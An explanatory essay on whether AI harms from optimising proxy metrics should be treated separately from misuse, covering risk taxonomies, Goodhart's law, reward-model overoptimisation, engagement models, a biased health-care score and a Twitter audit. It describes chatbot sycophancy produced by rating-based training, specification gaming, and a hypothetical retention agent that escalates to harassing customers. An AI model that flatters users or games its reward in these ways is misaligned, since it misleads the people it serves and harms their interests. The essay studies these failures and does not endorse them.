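# Should AI harms from optimising metrics be treated separately from misuse?

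## What the two kinds of harm are, and what separate treatment would mean

People who study artificial intelligence (AI) safety often sort harms by cause. In misuse, a user deliberately gets an AI system to help cause harm, against the developer's wishes. Harm can also come from a system that does a badly chosen job very well. Companies train and run AI systems to increase things they can measure, such as clicks, ratings or time spent in an app, because the things they would rather increase, such as satisfaction or sound advice, are hard to measure. A measure that stands in for a goal is called a proxy metric. Critics argue that harm from proxy metrics gets much less research and testing in AI safety work than misuse does, and some want to treat it separately. Others answer that misuse is more urgent and easier to act on.

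Two invented cases show the difference. In the first, a fraudster tells a chatbot that he is writing a novel and asks for a hundred text messages in the voice of a grandchild stranded abroad. The chatbot writes them, he sends them to strangers, and a few grandparents pay.

A woman asks a chatbot whether to put her savings into her brother-in-law's restaurant. The company behind the chatbot trains it on user ratings, and users tend to give higher ratings to answers that agree with them. After many rounds of training, the chatbot usually agrees with users, so it calls the restaurant a bold and well-considered plan. She gives the answer the top rating, invests, and loses the money.

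The restaurant is made up, but the mechanism is real. Researchers call a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests sycophancy. *Position* (2026), a paper on chatbots and well-being, traces it to training in which the labels people attach to answers reward affirmation, so that models come to treat supporting a person as the same thing as endorsing that person's beliefs. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) adds that developers have little incentive to curb flattery because it drives engagement.

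### Two questions that tell the cases apart

The fraudster intended harm, but nobody in the restaurant case did. The woman wanted advice, the company wanted satisfied customers, and the people who rated earlier answers were only saying what they liked.

The two cases also differ in what makes the harm grow. The scam does more harm the more the fraudster succeeds, so anything that makes him fail, such as a refusal, a closed account or a suspicious bank, reduces the harm. The restaurant case has no such person to stop. Its harm grows as the chatbot gets better at winning approval, which is its target. Training pushes a model to increase a score, called the reward signal, and here the chatbot is increasing that score as it was trained to do.

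Metric-driven harm is harm that arises because a system, or the firm running it, succeeds in raising a proxy metric. It requires no intent to harm, and not every proxy metric causes it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) illustrates the logic with a measure M and a goal V. M and V may rise together in the data a designer has examined, but the actions that yield the most M need not yield the most V. Whether M and V diverge depends on the measure, the choices open to the system and its surroundings, and harder optimisation does not always make things worse.

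Some cases are hard to classify. A scammer who uses software to test thousands of wordings and keep whichever brings in the most money is optimising a metric, but this is misuse because he does it to rob people. The chatbot's maker would be harder to classify if it learned from its own records that flattery was costing some users their savings, and carried on because high ratings sell subscriptions. It still would not want anyone to lose money, but because it knew about the harm, the claim that nobody intended it would be less convincing.

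Lawyers draw finer distinctions. A commenter under *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post that Jess Whittlestone co-wrote, lists five grades: intent, oblique intent (the harm is a known side effect), recklessness (a known chance of harm), negligence (a chance the person should have known about) and accident. The chatbot's maker can move from accident to oblique intent just by reading its own records and leaving the code unchanged. Some classifications of AI risk include such conduct. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), which surveys rival schemes, describes one that sorts risks by accountability and lists "willful indifference" separately from criminal and state weaponisation. Metric-driven harm ranges from accidents to known side effects, but excludes harm that somebody intended.

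### How the vocabulary arose

In the late 2010s, writers on AI risk commonly divided it into accidents and misuse. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, accepted that this division had been useful but argued that it missed a great deal. They used "misuse" to mean people using AI unethically, most clearly with malicious motives, and "accidents" to mean harms from systems that behave in unintended ways. They argued that each term draws attention to the last step in a causal chain, either the person who abused the tool or the system that went wrong, and so policy focuses on that step too.

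Zwetsloot and Dafoe's historical example was the European railway system before the First World War. A prominent but still disputed interpretation is that interlocking timetables forced governments to make fast, all-or-nothing decisions about mobilisation, which helped cause the war. The trains ran as intended and nobody misused them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compared such situations to an avalanche, for which it may be more useful to ask what made the slope so steep than what set the snow moving.

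One of Uber's self-driving cars killed someone in early 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit. The case also somewhat resembles optimising a proxy metric, because how good the car looked had come to stand in for how good it was.

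Structural risk is risk from incentives and interactions among many actors, which changing one person or one system would not remove. The term became the usual name for what the older division into accidents and misuse left out. Zwetsloot and Dafoe offered it as a perspective, and *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* emphasises this. The post argues that anyone can view an accident or a misuse structurally, so it makes little sense to ask what share of AI risk "is" structural.

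Structural risk and metric-driven harm are easy to confuse, but a single firm can prevent some harms that have structural causes. Competition may well explain why the chatbot's maker trains on ratings and is slow to stop. The maker could still change its reward signal next month, and its own users would get less flattery.

Researchers still classify AI risks by intent, though no longer with the old pair of categories. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025) describes the AI Risk Repository, a database that Slattery and colleagues compiled in 2024 from 777 risks in 43 existing classifications. The database sorts each risk by whether a human or an AI caused it, whether the cause was intentional, and whether the harm came before or after deployment. None of these three criteria shows whether the system was meeting its target or failing to.

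### Google DeepMind's four areas

Two more recent schemes are influential, one from Google DeepMind, a leading AI laboratory, and one from an international panel. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), including Dafoe, present the DeepMind scheme in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. They are mainly concerned with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as systems that match or exceed highly skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks, and with harm severe enough to hurt humanity as a whole. They group together risks that have similar remedies, and they hold that the grouping applies to AI harms in general.

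| Area | What happens | An example from Shah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user intentionally has the system cause harm, against the developer's intent | A hacker gets help with attacks on critical infrastructure |
| Misalignment | The system knowingly causes harm, against the developer's intent | A system gives convincing answers that it knows to be incorrect |
| Mistakes | A short run of outputs causes harm that the system did not know would follow | An agent running a power grid overloads a line in need of maintenance |
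| Structural risks | Harm comes from interactions among many people, organisations or systems, and changing any one of them would not have prevented it | AI companions and AI-generated entertainment distract people from real relationships |

Shah and colleagues say these areas can overlap and don't cover every case, so a case that fits badly doesn't count against the classification. It is still useful to ask where the restaurant chatbot fits.

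The flattery is hardly a structural harm, because one company chose the reward signal and could have chosen another. It is also not a mistake in Shah and colleagues' sense, because it comes from a steady disposition produced by training rather than from missing information or one unlucky run of outputs. Their example of a present-day mistake is an AI system that took a joke seriously and recommended glue to keep the cheese on a pizza. A more capable system would have understood the joke, and they name greater capability as a major remedy for mistakes. But greater capability does not correct a chatbot's wrong target, and may well make the chatbot better at flattery.

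Misalignment, the remaining category, covers harm that an AI causes "knowingly", a word Shah and colleagues use very broadly. They count behaviour as misaligned if it causes harm for "intrinsic reasons that the system designers would not endorse", and an intrinsic reason is any factor present in the model or its training process, whether or not the model could put it into words. Flattery therefore counts, even if the chatbot does not know, in any ordinary sense, that it is doing wrong. The paper lists it as an example, citing an experiment in which a model's verdict on an argument matched the user's stated opinion 80% of the time. It also lists biased loan decisions, and it includes flawed reward functions as a source of misalignment, which it calls specification gaming.

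So the restaurant chatbot does fit the scheme, provided that its maker did not want flattery. A companion app would be harder to place if its developer wanted users to spend as many hours in it as possible and successfully trained it for that, while some users grew lonelier. This is not misuse, because no user is trying to hurt anyone. It is not plainly misalignment, because the system is doing what its developer intended. Shah and colleagues place AI companions under structural risks, but those are problems among many agents, and here a single firm decided to train for hours of use.

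A defender of the scheme could answthat the owner endorses the hours but not the loneliness, and that no designer would endorse keeping people in the app by making them lonelier. That may be right, but the classification then depends on what a company would endorse if asked, and a company may have good reasons to avoid the question. The 2019 wording was more flexible. If misuse means using AI unethically, the owner of the companion app may be a misuser. The DeepMind scheme defines both misuse and misalignment by the developer's intent, so harm from a metric the developer is happy with fits neither category.

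The label has practical consequences. Shah and colleagues set out research programmes for misuse and misalignment but leave mistakes and structural risks out of scope. The same training method, used on users in much the same way, can therefore fall inside or outside a laboratory's safety agenda depending on what the firm intended. The label also affects where to look for the harm, because they hold that examining the model is enough to assess misalignment for given inputs, whereas the other areas require looking at how people use it. Researchers can find flattery in a transcript, but they can't tell from it whether a year of flattery has left somebody worse off.

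### The International AI Safety Report's three categories

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence on general-purpose AI, with advisers nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. It sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and it too says the categories overlap.

Metric-driven harm appears under all three. The part on malicious use covers products that developers have optimised for engagement, including some AI companions, which can foster dependence and reinforce harmful beliefs. The part on malfunctions describes how a system goes wrong when its goal is an imperfect proxy for the intended one. In one experiment, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, without making the answers more accurate. Sycophancy and emotional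 dependence also appear under systemic risks, as threats to people's ability to form their own judgements. Each placement is reasonable, but a reader who wants to know how much harm proxy metrics do has to collect the evidence from three places, including the part on malicious use.

Bengio and colleagues also define misalignment more broadly than Shah and colleagues do. They call a system misaligned if it tends to behave in ways that conflict with the intentions of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole, depending on the context. By that definition, the companion app could be misaligned with its users or with society even if its owner was pleased with it, and regardless of what the system knows. Two people who disagree about whether a product is "misaligned" may only be using definitions from different documents.

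"Systemic" also has more than one meaning. The *International AI Safety Report* uses it for risks that result from the widespread deployment of highly capable AI across society and the economy. Bengio and colleagues point out in a footnote that the European Union's AI Act uses it for risks of large-scale harm from general-purpose AI models.

"Systemic" does not mean the same as "metric-driven" in either sense. Bengio and colleagues count effects on jobs among the systemic risks, and cite a study of one online labour platform where, four months after the release of ChatGPT, writing jobs had fallen by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2%. A faulty metric isn't needed to explain these falls, because writers lose income even if the clients who buy cheaper text from a machine are getting exactly what they want.

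A faulty metric can also cause harm on a small scale. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) classifies the harm done by AI agents (systems that act on their own rather than only answer) by what their operators intended. It describes a hypothetical customer-retention agent told to reduce churn, the rate at which customers leave. The agent finds that guilt-laden follow-up messages reduce cancellations, and it escalates until it is harassing people. This could happen with one well-meaning operator and a few dozen customers. If thousands of firms used the same agent, the harm would also become systemic in the sense used by the *International AI Safety Report*, but it would be metric-driven at either scale.

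### Five things that "separate treatment" could mean

A call to treat metric-driven harm separately could be a call for any of five things.

- Its own category in a classification of risks. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), a scheme for auditors, does this for security and misuse, on the ground that modelling an attacker and checking quality are different disciplines.
- A launch-blocking evaluation, meaning a test that stops a release when the model fails it. A laboratory might hold back any chatbot that endorsed users' bad plans more often than a set limit.
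- A research budget. A funder might reserve a fixed share of its grants for studies of models trained on user approval.
- An institutional mandate, which gives some body the job of watching for the harm. Bengio and colleagues narrowed their 2026 edition to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, dropping bias and privacy among other subjects, partly to complement the work of a United Nations scientific panel.
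- A legal duty. A statute might oblige a company to find out what its engagement target does to users and to act on the answer.

Any of these can exist without the others. A laboratory could adopt the test for flattery and still classify flattery as misalignment, and a legislature could impose the duty whatever researchers call the harm. A new category doesn't by itself fund experiments or stop launches, but it can change who looks at a problem. The Eticas taxonomy places unintentional failures under reliability, where an auditor would naturally check whether a system does what its operator set it to do. The retention agent would pass that check because cancellations are down.

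The five also differ in the resources and evidence they require. Adding a heading to a taxonomy takes almost no effort, and a good argument about definitions may be enough to justify it. A research budget takes money from other work, so its advocates have to show that something important is still unknown. The launch-blocking evaluation requires the most scientific evidence. Somebody has to decide how much flattery is too much, measure it reliably before release, and persuade a company to hold back a product that its users rate highly.

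## How optimising a metric produces harm

A laboratory can hold back a product over metric-driven harm only if a test detects the harm, and whether a test can detect it depends on how the harm arises. Most explanations start from Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once people optimise it. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart warned, in the context of monetary policy, that statistical patterns tend to collapse once somebody uses them for control. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

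The remedy for a failed measure depends on why it failed, which Goodhart's law doesn't explain. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Only adversarial failure requires a second party with its own aims.

### Choosing by a noisy score

A basketball coach who picks players by height alone will choose some who play badly. Height correlates with ability, but imperfectly, so the tallest candidate is rarely the best player. This is an example of regressional failure, in which selecting for a high score also selects for whatever separates the score from the goal, including luck.

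The size of the effect is easy to work out in a simple case. Suppose that a proxy score P is the sum of a true value V and some noise N, that V and N are independent, and that both follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero. Then:

expected V at score P = P × var(V) / (var(V) + var(N))

If the value and the noise have equal variances, the fraction is one half. An answer that scores 4 then has an expected true value of 2, and the other 2 is, on average, noise.

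This is a disappointment rather than a harm. An answer that scores 6 has an expected value of only 3, but a lower-scoring answer would have a lower expected value still. Anyone who knows the two variances can also correct for the luck in advance, which is why *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems in the theory of AI agents, calls this the easiest of the four to beat. A forum post, *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, objects that this is just the error in any imperfect measure and not what Goodhart's law is about. For the study of harm, the objection seems right, because under these assumptions raising the score never lowers the expected value.

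Developers often train language models against a reward model, a second model that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer and supplies the reward signal. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens as this optimisation gets stronger. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they used one large reward model in place of the humans and called its score the "gold" score. They trained other reward models, most of them far smaller, to imitate its judgements, and then optimised language models against these imitations. In the simplest method, the language model writes n answers and the researchers keep the one that the imitation scores highest.

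The gold score rose and then fell, while the imitation's own score kept rising. For the pick-the-favourite method, Gao and colleagues fitted the curve R = d(α − βd), where R is the gain in gold score and d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from those the model would ordinarily give. α sets the early gain and β the later loss. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance. They chose this formula after seeing data for up to 1,000 answers per question, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

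More training data for the imitation raised the gold score and reduced the decline. A larger language model gained less from the optimisation but did not over-optimise more, which counts against any simple rule that more capable systems exploit a faulty metric more. The experiment used models of the GPT-3 generation, and the "gold" judge was itself a model, so the results are better evidence of the general pattern than of how large the problem is in current products.

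Gao and colleagues point out that the formula for normal noise cannot produce such a curve, so either the noise has some other shape or another mechanism is at work. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) study the shape of the noise in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. They prove that its tail, meaning how often extreme errors occur, determines whether over-optimising is merely useless for the true goal or harmful to it. With normal noise, enormous errors almost never occur. If the noise has a long tail, they are rare but still occur, and a system that searches for the highest scores is likely to find them. The halving in the example above therefore depends on an assumption about rare, extreme errors, which are the hardest to observe in a modest sample.

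### Failures that are not just noise

In extremal failure, optimisation pushes a proxy beyond the range in which anyone has checked that it tracks the goal. Among ordinary tall basketball players, for example, extra height usually helps, but the tallest man on record, at 2.72 metres, needed leg braces to walk. A coach could not have foreseen this from data on those players.

Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways this kind of failure comes about. The fitted rule may be too simple, such as a straight line through a relationship that curves beyond the observed data. Or the relationship may change at some boundary, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds above its design limit. A chatbot could fail in a similar way if, among the answers raters have seen, the warmer ones are also the more helpful ones. Training for approval could then produce answers far warmer than any in the sample, with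 very little advice in them. *Embedded Agency* treats this kind of failure as harder to anticipate than regressional failure, because behaviour can change sharply as a system scales up.

Causal failure occurs when acting on the proxy changes its relationship to the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a planner who uses a model of wind speeds to place windmills. If the planner puts enough of them in one windy area, they slow the wind, and the model no longer applies. An optimiser can also raise a proxy without advancing the goal. Care tends to make answers longer, so a company might reward length, and its chatbot would learn to pad its answers without taking more care.

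Manheim considers causal failure the most worrying of the three kinds that need no adversary. In a follow-up post, *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks*, he argues that developers can limit the other two, regressional and extremal failure, by optimising less hard and checking results before going further. This caution helps less when the developer has misunderstood what causes what. He also expects such mistakes to appear in full use rather than in limited trials, because people running a trial usually restrict the system to actions whose effects they already understand. Some of the damage may show only after a long delay. He calls these views provisional and offers no experiment to support them. If he is right, an evaluation that systems must pass before launch would miss some metric-driven harm, however well it was designed.

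Adversarial failure requires someone else to respond to the metric. In a possibly untrue story about colonial India, British officials paid a reward for dead cobras, and people began breeding cobras to collect it. The scheme ended with more snakes than before. The breeders wanted money and didn't want anyone to be bitten, so even adversarial failure can cause unintentional harm.

Some misuse also exploits imperfect metrics. A chatbot that refuses dangerous requests has to rely largely on their wording as a proxy for the user's purpose, so a fraudster may get help by claiming to be writing a novel. Better measurement would therefore help prevent some misuse too.

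### What the metric leaves out

A proxy can diverge from its goal without leaving anyone worse off than before. Harm usually occurs when optimising the metric diverts scarce resources, such as time, money or attention, from things the metric does not measure.

Suppose an app's team has ten units of effort to split between appeal, a, and usefulness, b. The app's value to its users is √a + √b, so each extra unit of either adds less than the one before. The company's metric measures only appeal.

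| Appeal, a (the metric) | Usefulness, b | True value, √a + √b |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 4.24 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| 9 | 1 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

Between 2 and 5, the metric and the value rise together, so a manager who checked at that stage would conclude that appeal was a good thing to measure. After 5, the team keeps optimising in the same way and the metric keeps rising, but the value falls. The last unit of effort does the most damage because it removes the last of the usefulness, leaving the app's value a quarter lower than when the team began.

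Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, turn this pattern into a general model. People value several attributes of the world, limited resources force trade-offs between them, and a system steadily raises a proxy that counts only some of them. Their example is a content recommendation service whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Total value is the sum of the four amounts, and the budget limits the sum of their squares to 100. The best mix is five of each, for a total of 20. If the designers measure only revenue and engagement quality, and no amount can fall below zero, the system ends with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a total of about 14.1. In the paper's own run, value rises for a while and then drops quickly, whichever attributes the designers measure.

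They prove that if the process settles down, every uncounted attribute ends up at its lowest possible level. If the app still had some usefulness left, the team could raise the metric again by moving a little effort from usefulness to appeal, so the optimisation would not be finished.

An attribute at its minimum isn't necessarily a disaster, however. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that the loss can become as large as one likes, but this result needs stronger assumptions:

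- The proxy omits at least one thing that people value, and nobody revises it along the way.
- Every attribute draws on limited resources, so that beyond some point more of one means less of another.
- The system eventually pushes the proxy as high as it will go.
- A big enough change in any direction is either unaffordable or bad. This is roughly what they mean by a condition called compactness. Diminishing returns, of the kind that the square roots produce in the app example, secure it when combined with some technical conditions.
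- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough for its loss to outweigh whatever the proxy gains.

The app example does not meet the last condition. Usefulness cannot go below zero, so the worst possible outcome is 3.16. The harm could grow without limit only if the app could become worse than useless, for instance by depriving its users of more and more sleep.

Neth argues in *Against Proxy Optimization* that compactness is too weak a condition, because a situation can satisfy it and still improve under the proxy if the omitted attributes cannot fall very far. He also argues that it is too strong, because it excludes any measure of value that has a floor, and things can go wrong even when there is a limit to how bad they can get.

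Neth replaces it with two conditions that are easier to check against a real case. Minimal Balance holds if, in the best achievable state, at least one omitted attribute is above its minimum. A system that maximises the proxy will then miss the best state, but it may still improve on the present, and a crude metric can help a lot if an organisation starts out badly run. Suppose the app's team had been wasting most of its time, with one unit of effort on appeal and one on usefulness, for a value of 2. Putting all ten units into appeal would raise the value to 3.16, which is well below the best achievable value of 4.47 but still leaves users better off than before.

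Actual Balance holds if some omitted attribute is now above its minimum, and if every achievable state in which that attribute hits its minimum is worse than the present one. A team that starts with two units on appeal and eight on usefulness meets this condition, since an app with no usefulness is worth at most 3.16 and theirs is already worth 4.24. Maximising appeal must eventually leave their users worse off than if the team had done nothing. Neth's own example is a university department that maximises its number of publications. If its papers now have some significance, and no quantity of insignificant papers could make up for losing it, the department will eventually do worse research than it does today.

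Optimising a narrow metric sometimes does no harm. If each unit of appeal were worth 2 and each unit of usefulness 1, with no diminishing returns, the best plan would be to spend all ten units on appeal, and optimising a metric that counted only appeal would produce the same plan. So critics who show that a product's maker optimises a proxy also have to show that the metric omits something that matters, that the product still has some of it to lose, and that the gains elsewhere would not make up for the loss.

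These results also concern the long run, and Neth stresses that they do not show how quickly the effects would occur. They show how a forecast like Paul Christiano's, in which systems that pursue easily measured goals cause a slow catastrophe, could come true, but they do not establish when it would happen or how likely it is.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two remedies. Designers can build systems that leave the attributes the proxy omits unchanged, or people can keep revising the proxy to cover whatever matters most at the time. Revision works only if the system changes the world slowly enough for people to keep up. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, combining the two remedies leads to the best possible state. Neth replies that both require people to measure the things that were too hard to measure in the first place. Using several metrics can help, but they may all omit the same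 thing.

Neth's own, more modest suggestion is to stop when things start to get worse. In the app example, that means stopping soon after 5. This requires knowing only whether value is rising or falling, not measuring it exactly. Even that can be hard to tell, because the effects may arrive late or something else may be causing the decline.

### Using a product more than one would choose to

Many companies judge how much users value a product by watching what they do. If people stay longer, the company infers that they like the product more. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows how this inference can fail even when a company's only goal is to make its users happy.

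Kleinberg and colleagues compare the company to a party host who notices that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips and refills it, while the guest hopes somebody will take the bowl away. In their model, each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self. The impulsive self reaches for the next item whenever the current one appeals to it. The reflective self decides only when the impulsive self isn't interested, but Kleinberg and colleagues count its preferences as what the person really wants.

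Four quantities describe a visit. Each item is worth v on average to the reflective self, and the time it takes would be worth W elsewhere. After each item there is a probability q that the reflective self still wants more. There is also a probability p that the impulsive self carries on regardless, which Kleinberg and colleagues call the content's moreishness. The reflective self wants 1/(1 − q) items on average. Once it has had enough, the impulsive self takes another p/(1 − p) on average, and these bring no benefit and cost W each. This gives:

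expected benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

When an app is more moreish, meaning harder to stop using, users stay longer each session and benefit less. If they expect, on reflection, to end up worse off, they don't open the app at all.

For illustration, suppose v is 2, W is 1 and q is 0.8, so the user wants five videos. With no moreishness (p = 0), she watches five and gains 5. If p is 0.5, she watches six and gains 4. If p is 0.75, she watches eight and gains 2. If p is five sixths, she watches ten, twice as many as she wanted, and gains nothing. If the company makes the videos any more moreish, she stops using the app.

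Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when moreishness is the only thing a company can change, the setting that maximises engagement gives the user no net benefit. The company sees engagement rise steadily until the user quits without warning, much as heavy users of social media sometimes announce that they are deleting their accounts.

Moreish content isn't always bad. The impulsive self may be drawn to things that the reflective self also enjoys, so engagement and benefit can rise together up to a point. Kleinberg and colleagues show that engagement is a reasonable guide when no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable. They also find that engagement can mislead even when no impulsive self is involved. For example, a long series of instructional videos keeps people watching longer than one short video that answers their question, but serves them worse.

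The model explains how overuse could arise but does not measure how common it is. It also assumes that a user's reflective self is the real one, which some people may dispute. Kleinberg and colleagues cite experiments in which people who agreed to stay off social media seemed no less happy afterwards, and some seemed happier. These results fit the model but don't rule out other explanations.

### Why A/B tests miss the loss

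Companies usually decide whether to release a change by running an A/B test. They show the old version to one random group of users and the new version to another, and compare the groups on some measure. Random assignment makes this a good way to find out whether the change caused a difference in that measure.

Suppose a test finds that a new version lengthens the average session from five videos to eight. With the numbers used above, the company could have done this by raising moreishness from 0 to 0.75, which cuts the user's benefit from 5 to 2. It could also have made videos that hold her genuine interest for longer, raising q from 0.8 to 0.875 and her benefit from 5 to 8. Because both changes produce the same average session length, testing a million more users would measure that length more precisely but wouldn't show which change the company had made.

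The team with ten units of effort has the same problem. Raising appeal from 2 to 3 and raising it from 8 to 9 each increase the metric by one, but the first adds about 0.14 to the true value and the second subtracts about 0.24. If the team releases every version that wins its test, it will keep raising appeal past the best point, and each test will look like a success.

Gao and colleagues could see their gold score fall only because it came from a separate model that they did not optimise against. A company that tracked only the imitation's score would have seen steady improvement. Similarly, a 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o did well in A/B tests but turned out to flatter users.

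To detect the loss, the company therefore needs a second measure that it is not already optimising. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest surveys. A company gets far fewer survey answers than clicks, too few to guide every decision, but enough to check whether satisfaction tends to rise or fall as engagement increases. It can also ask people how long they meant to stay and compare that with how long they stayed. In the model the difference is p/(1 − p), so the company can calculate the moreishness directly from it. If satisfaction rises with session length at first but falls in the longest sessions, the content is probably both valuable and very moreish, and the company could help its users stop sooner.

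A survey is still a proxy, and it can fail like any other once a company starts to optimise it. Its results also depend on when people are asked. The woman who asked a chatbot about her brother-in-law's restaurant gave its answer the top rating, and she would have rated it just as highly in a survey that evening. The company would have had to ask her again after the money was gone to learn that the advice was bad.

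## Harm from metrics in deployed systems

The maker of the restaurant chatbot had no record of what became of the woman's savings. Hospitals do record how ill their patients are, so researchers can compare a score with the illness it was meant to measure. This comparison is harder for social media feeds and chat assistants because nobody keeps a similar record of users' political feelings or the quality of their decisions.

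### A health-care score that predicted cost

American health systems run programmes that give extra care to patients with complex medical needs. Places are limited, so many systems buy software that gives each patient a risk score and use the scores to decide whom to help.

The score should pick out the patients who would benefit most from the programme, but nobody can observe that benefit in advance. According to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, the approach assumes that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most. Need is also hard to measure, so developers often have the software predict future medical costs as a proxy for it.

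Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one widely used algorithm of this kind in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*. Among patients with the same risk score, Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients, with more signs of uncontrolled illness. The two groups would have been about equally ill if the score had tracked need equally well in both. The algorithm forecast spending, and health systems spend less on Black patients because they have less access to care.

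Suppose two women have equally severe diabetes. One lives near a clinic, goes every month and costs her insurer $12,000 a year. The other can't easily take time off work, goes twice a year and costs $5,000. An algorithm could forecast both costs correctly, but anyone who used its forecasts to judge health would think the second woman was much healthier. A more powerful algorithm would forecast costs more accurately without correcting that mistake.

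The usual check on such software, comparing its forecasts with what later happened, therefore did not expose the problem. The algorithm predicted costs equally well for Black and White patients, according to *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, a later paper on finding such faults. Obermeyer and colleagues found the gap by comparing the scores with a separate measure of illness.

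Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that removing the disparity would raise the percentage of Black patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. According to a summary of their work, the bias cut the number of Black patients the software identified for extra care by more than half. These figures measure access to the programme. How much Black patients' health suffered depends on how much the programme helps, which is the assumption in the MIT slides.

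The remedy was to change the label, the quantity that the software learns to predict. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) credits Obermeyer and colleagues with showing that replacing spending with a more direct measure of medical need makes patient selection more accurate and more equitable. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (2026) describes a corrected algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues developed afterwards, with much fairer and more accurate predictions. The same paper cautions that the original finding comes from one algorithm at one academic medical centre.

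In the seven years since this case, researchers have used it to develop ways of catching similar faults. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* studies how the choice of risk factors, as well as the choice of label, affects which patients the same kind of programme selects. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* tests a tool called AEquity on 1,024 patients, half of them Black and half White, who made up 3% of the available data. Even with this small sample, the tool could help pick which of three labels (active chronic conditions, avoidable costs or total costs) produced the least bias. An auditor with a modest sample could therefore test for this fault before a hospital uses a score, although the study used old records and does not show that hospitals run such tests.

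Of the three kinds of system, this one has the clearest chain of cause and effect. Researchers could measure illness separately from cost and explain why the two diverged, and predicting something closer to illness reduced the problem.

### Ranking posts by predicted engagement

A social media platform has far more posts than a user will read, so it has to choose which to show first. Most platforms predict how likely the user is to engage with each post and rank the posts accordingly. In April 2023, for example, Twitter (now X) predicted ten kinds of engagement, including replying, retweeting and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. Engagement is a proxy for whether the user is glad to have seen the post, which is harder to observe.

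Much of the early evidence of harm was correlational. *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* (Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden, 2021) found that users were substantially more likely to share posts about political opponents. That gives an engagement-based algorithm a reason to promote such posts, but it does not show that the algorithm does so, because people may choose to follow angry accounts. Critics of YouTube had often made a similar unsupported inference, blaming its recommendations for leading people to extreme channels. Later studies found that many viewers had arrived through subscriptions or links from other sites.

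In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) audited Twitter to separate the algorithm's choices from the users' own. In February 2023 they recruited 806 users and collected, for each user, the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown them and the ten newest tweets from accounts they followed. Participants saw the tweets in random order, without knowing which set each came from, and answered questions about them, including whether they wanted to see tweets like that on Twitter.

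The table gives the average difference between the algorithm's tweets and the newest ones. The unit is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the answers vary. Researchers often call a difference of 0.2 small and one of 0.8 large.

| What participants reported | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Anger expressed in all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger they felt on reading the tweets | +0.27 |
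| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards political opponents | +0.24 |
| Warmth towards the other political side after reading | −0.17 |
| Wish to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wish to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

The last two rows matter most for the argument about metrics. Twitter's own A/B tests had shown that the engagement-based feed made people spend longer on the platform. Users slightly preferred the algorithm's choice of tweets overall, but they preferred the newest tweets when the subject was politics. On that subject, the algorithm was gaining attention with posts that people said they would rather not see. This fits Kleinberg and colleagues' model of the impulsive and reflective selves.

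The algorithm's tweets made readers feel slightly happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. Milli and colleagues had expected readers to feel happier and less angry, reasoning that people return to products that make them feel good.

The audit measured only reactions to single tweets on one occasion, and its participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey. Participants' own politics may also have affected how angry or hostile they judged a tweet to be, though ratings by the language model GPT-4 gave similar results.

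Milli and colleagues also tested a remedy. They took the twenty or so tweets that each person had rated and ranked them by whether the person wanted to see more like them. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan, but almost entirely because the ranking removed tweets from the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the reader's opponents stayed about as common as before. Ranking by stated preferences might therefore make a platform's users more comfortable but also more sheltered. A variant that favoured the less hostile tweet when two had the same rating avoided much of this, though a pool of twenty tweets is too small to show how either version would work on a whole platform.

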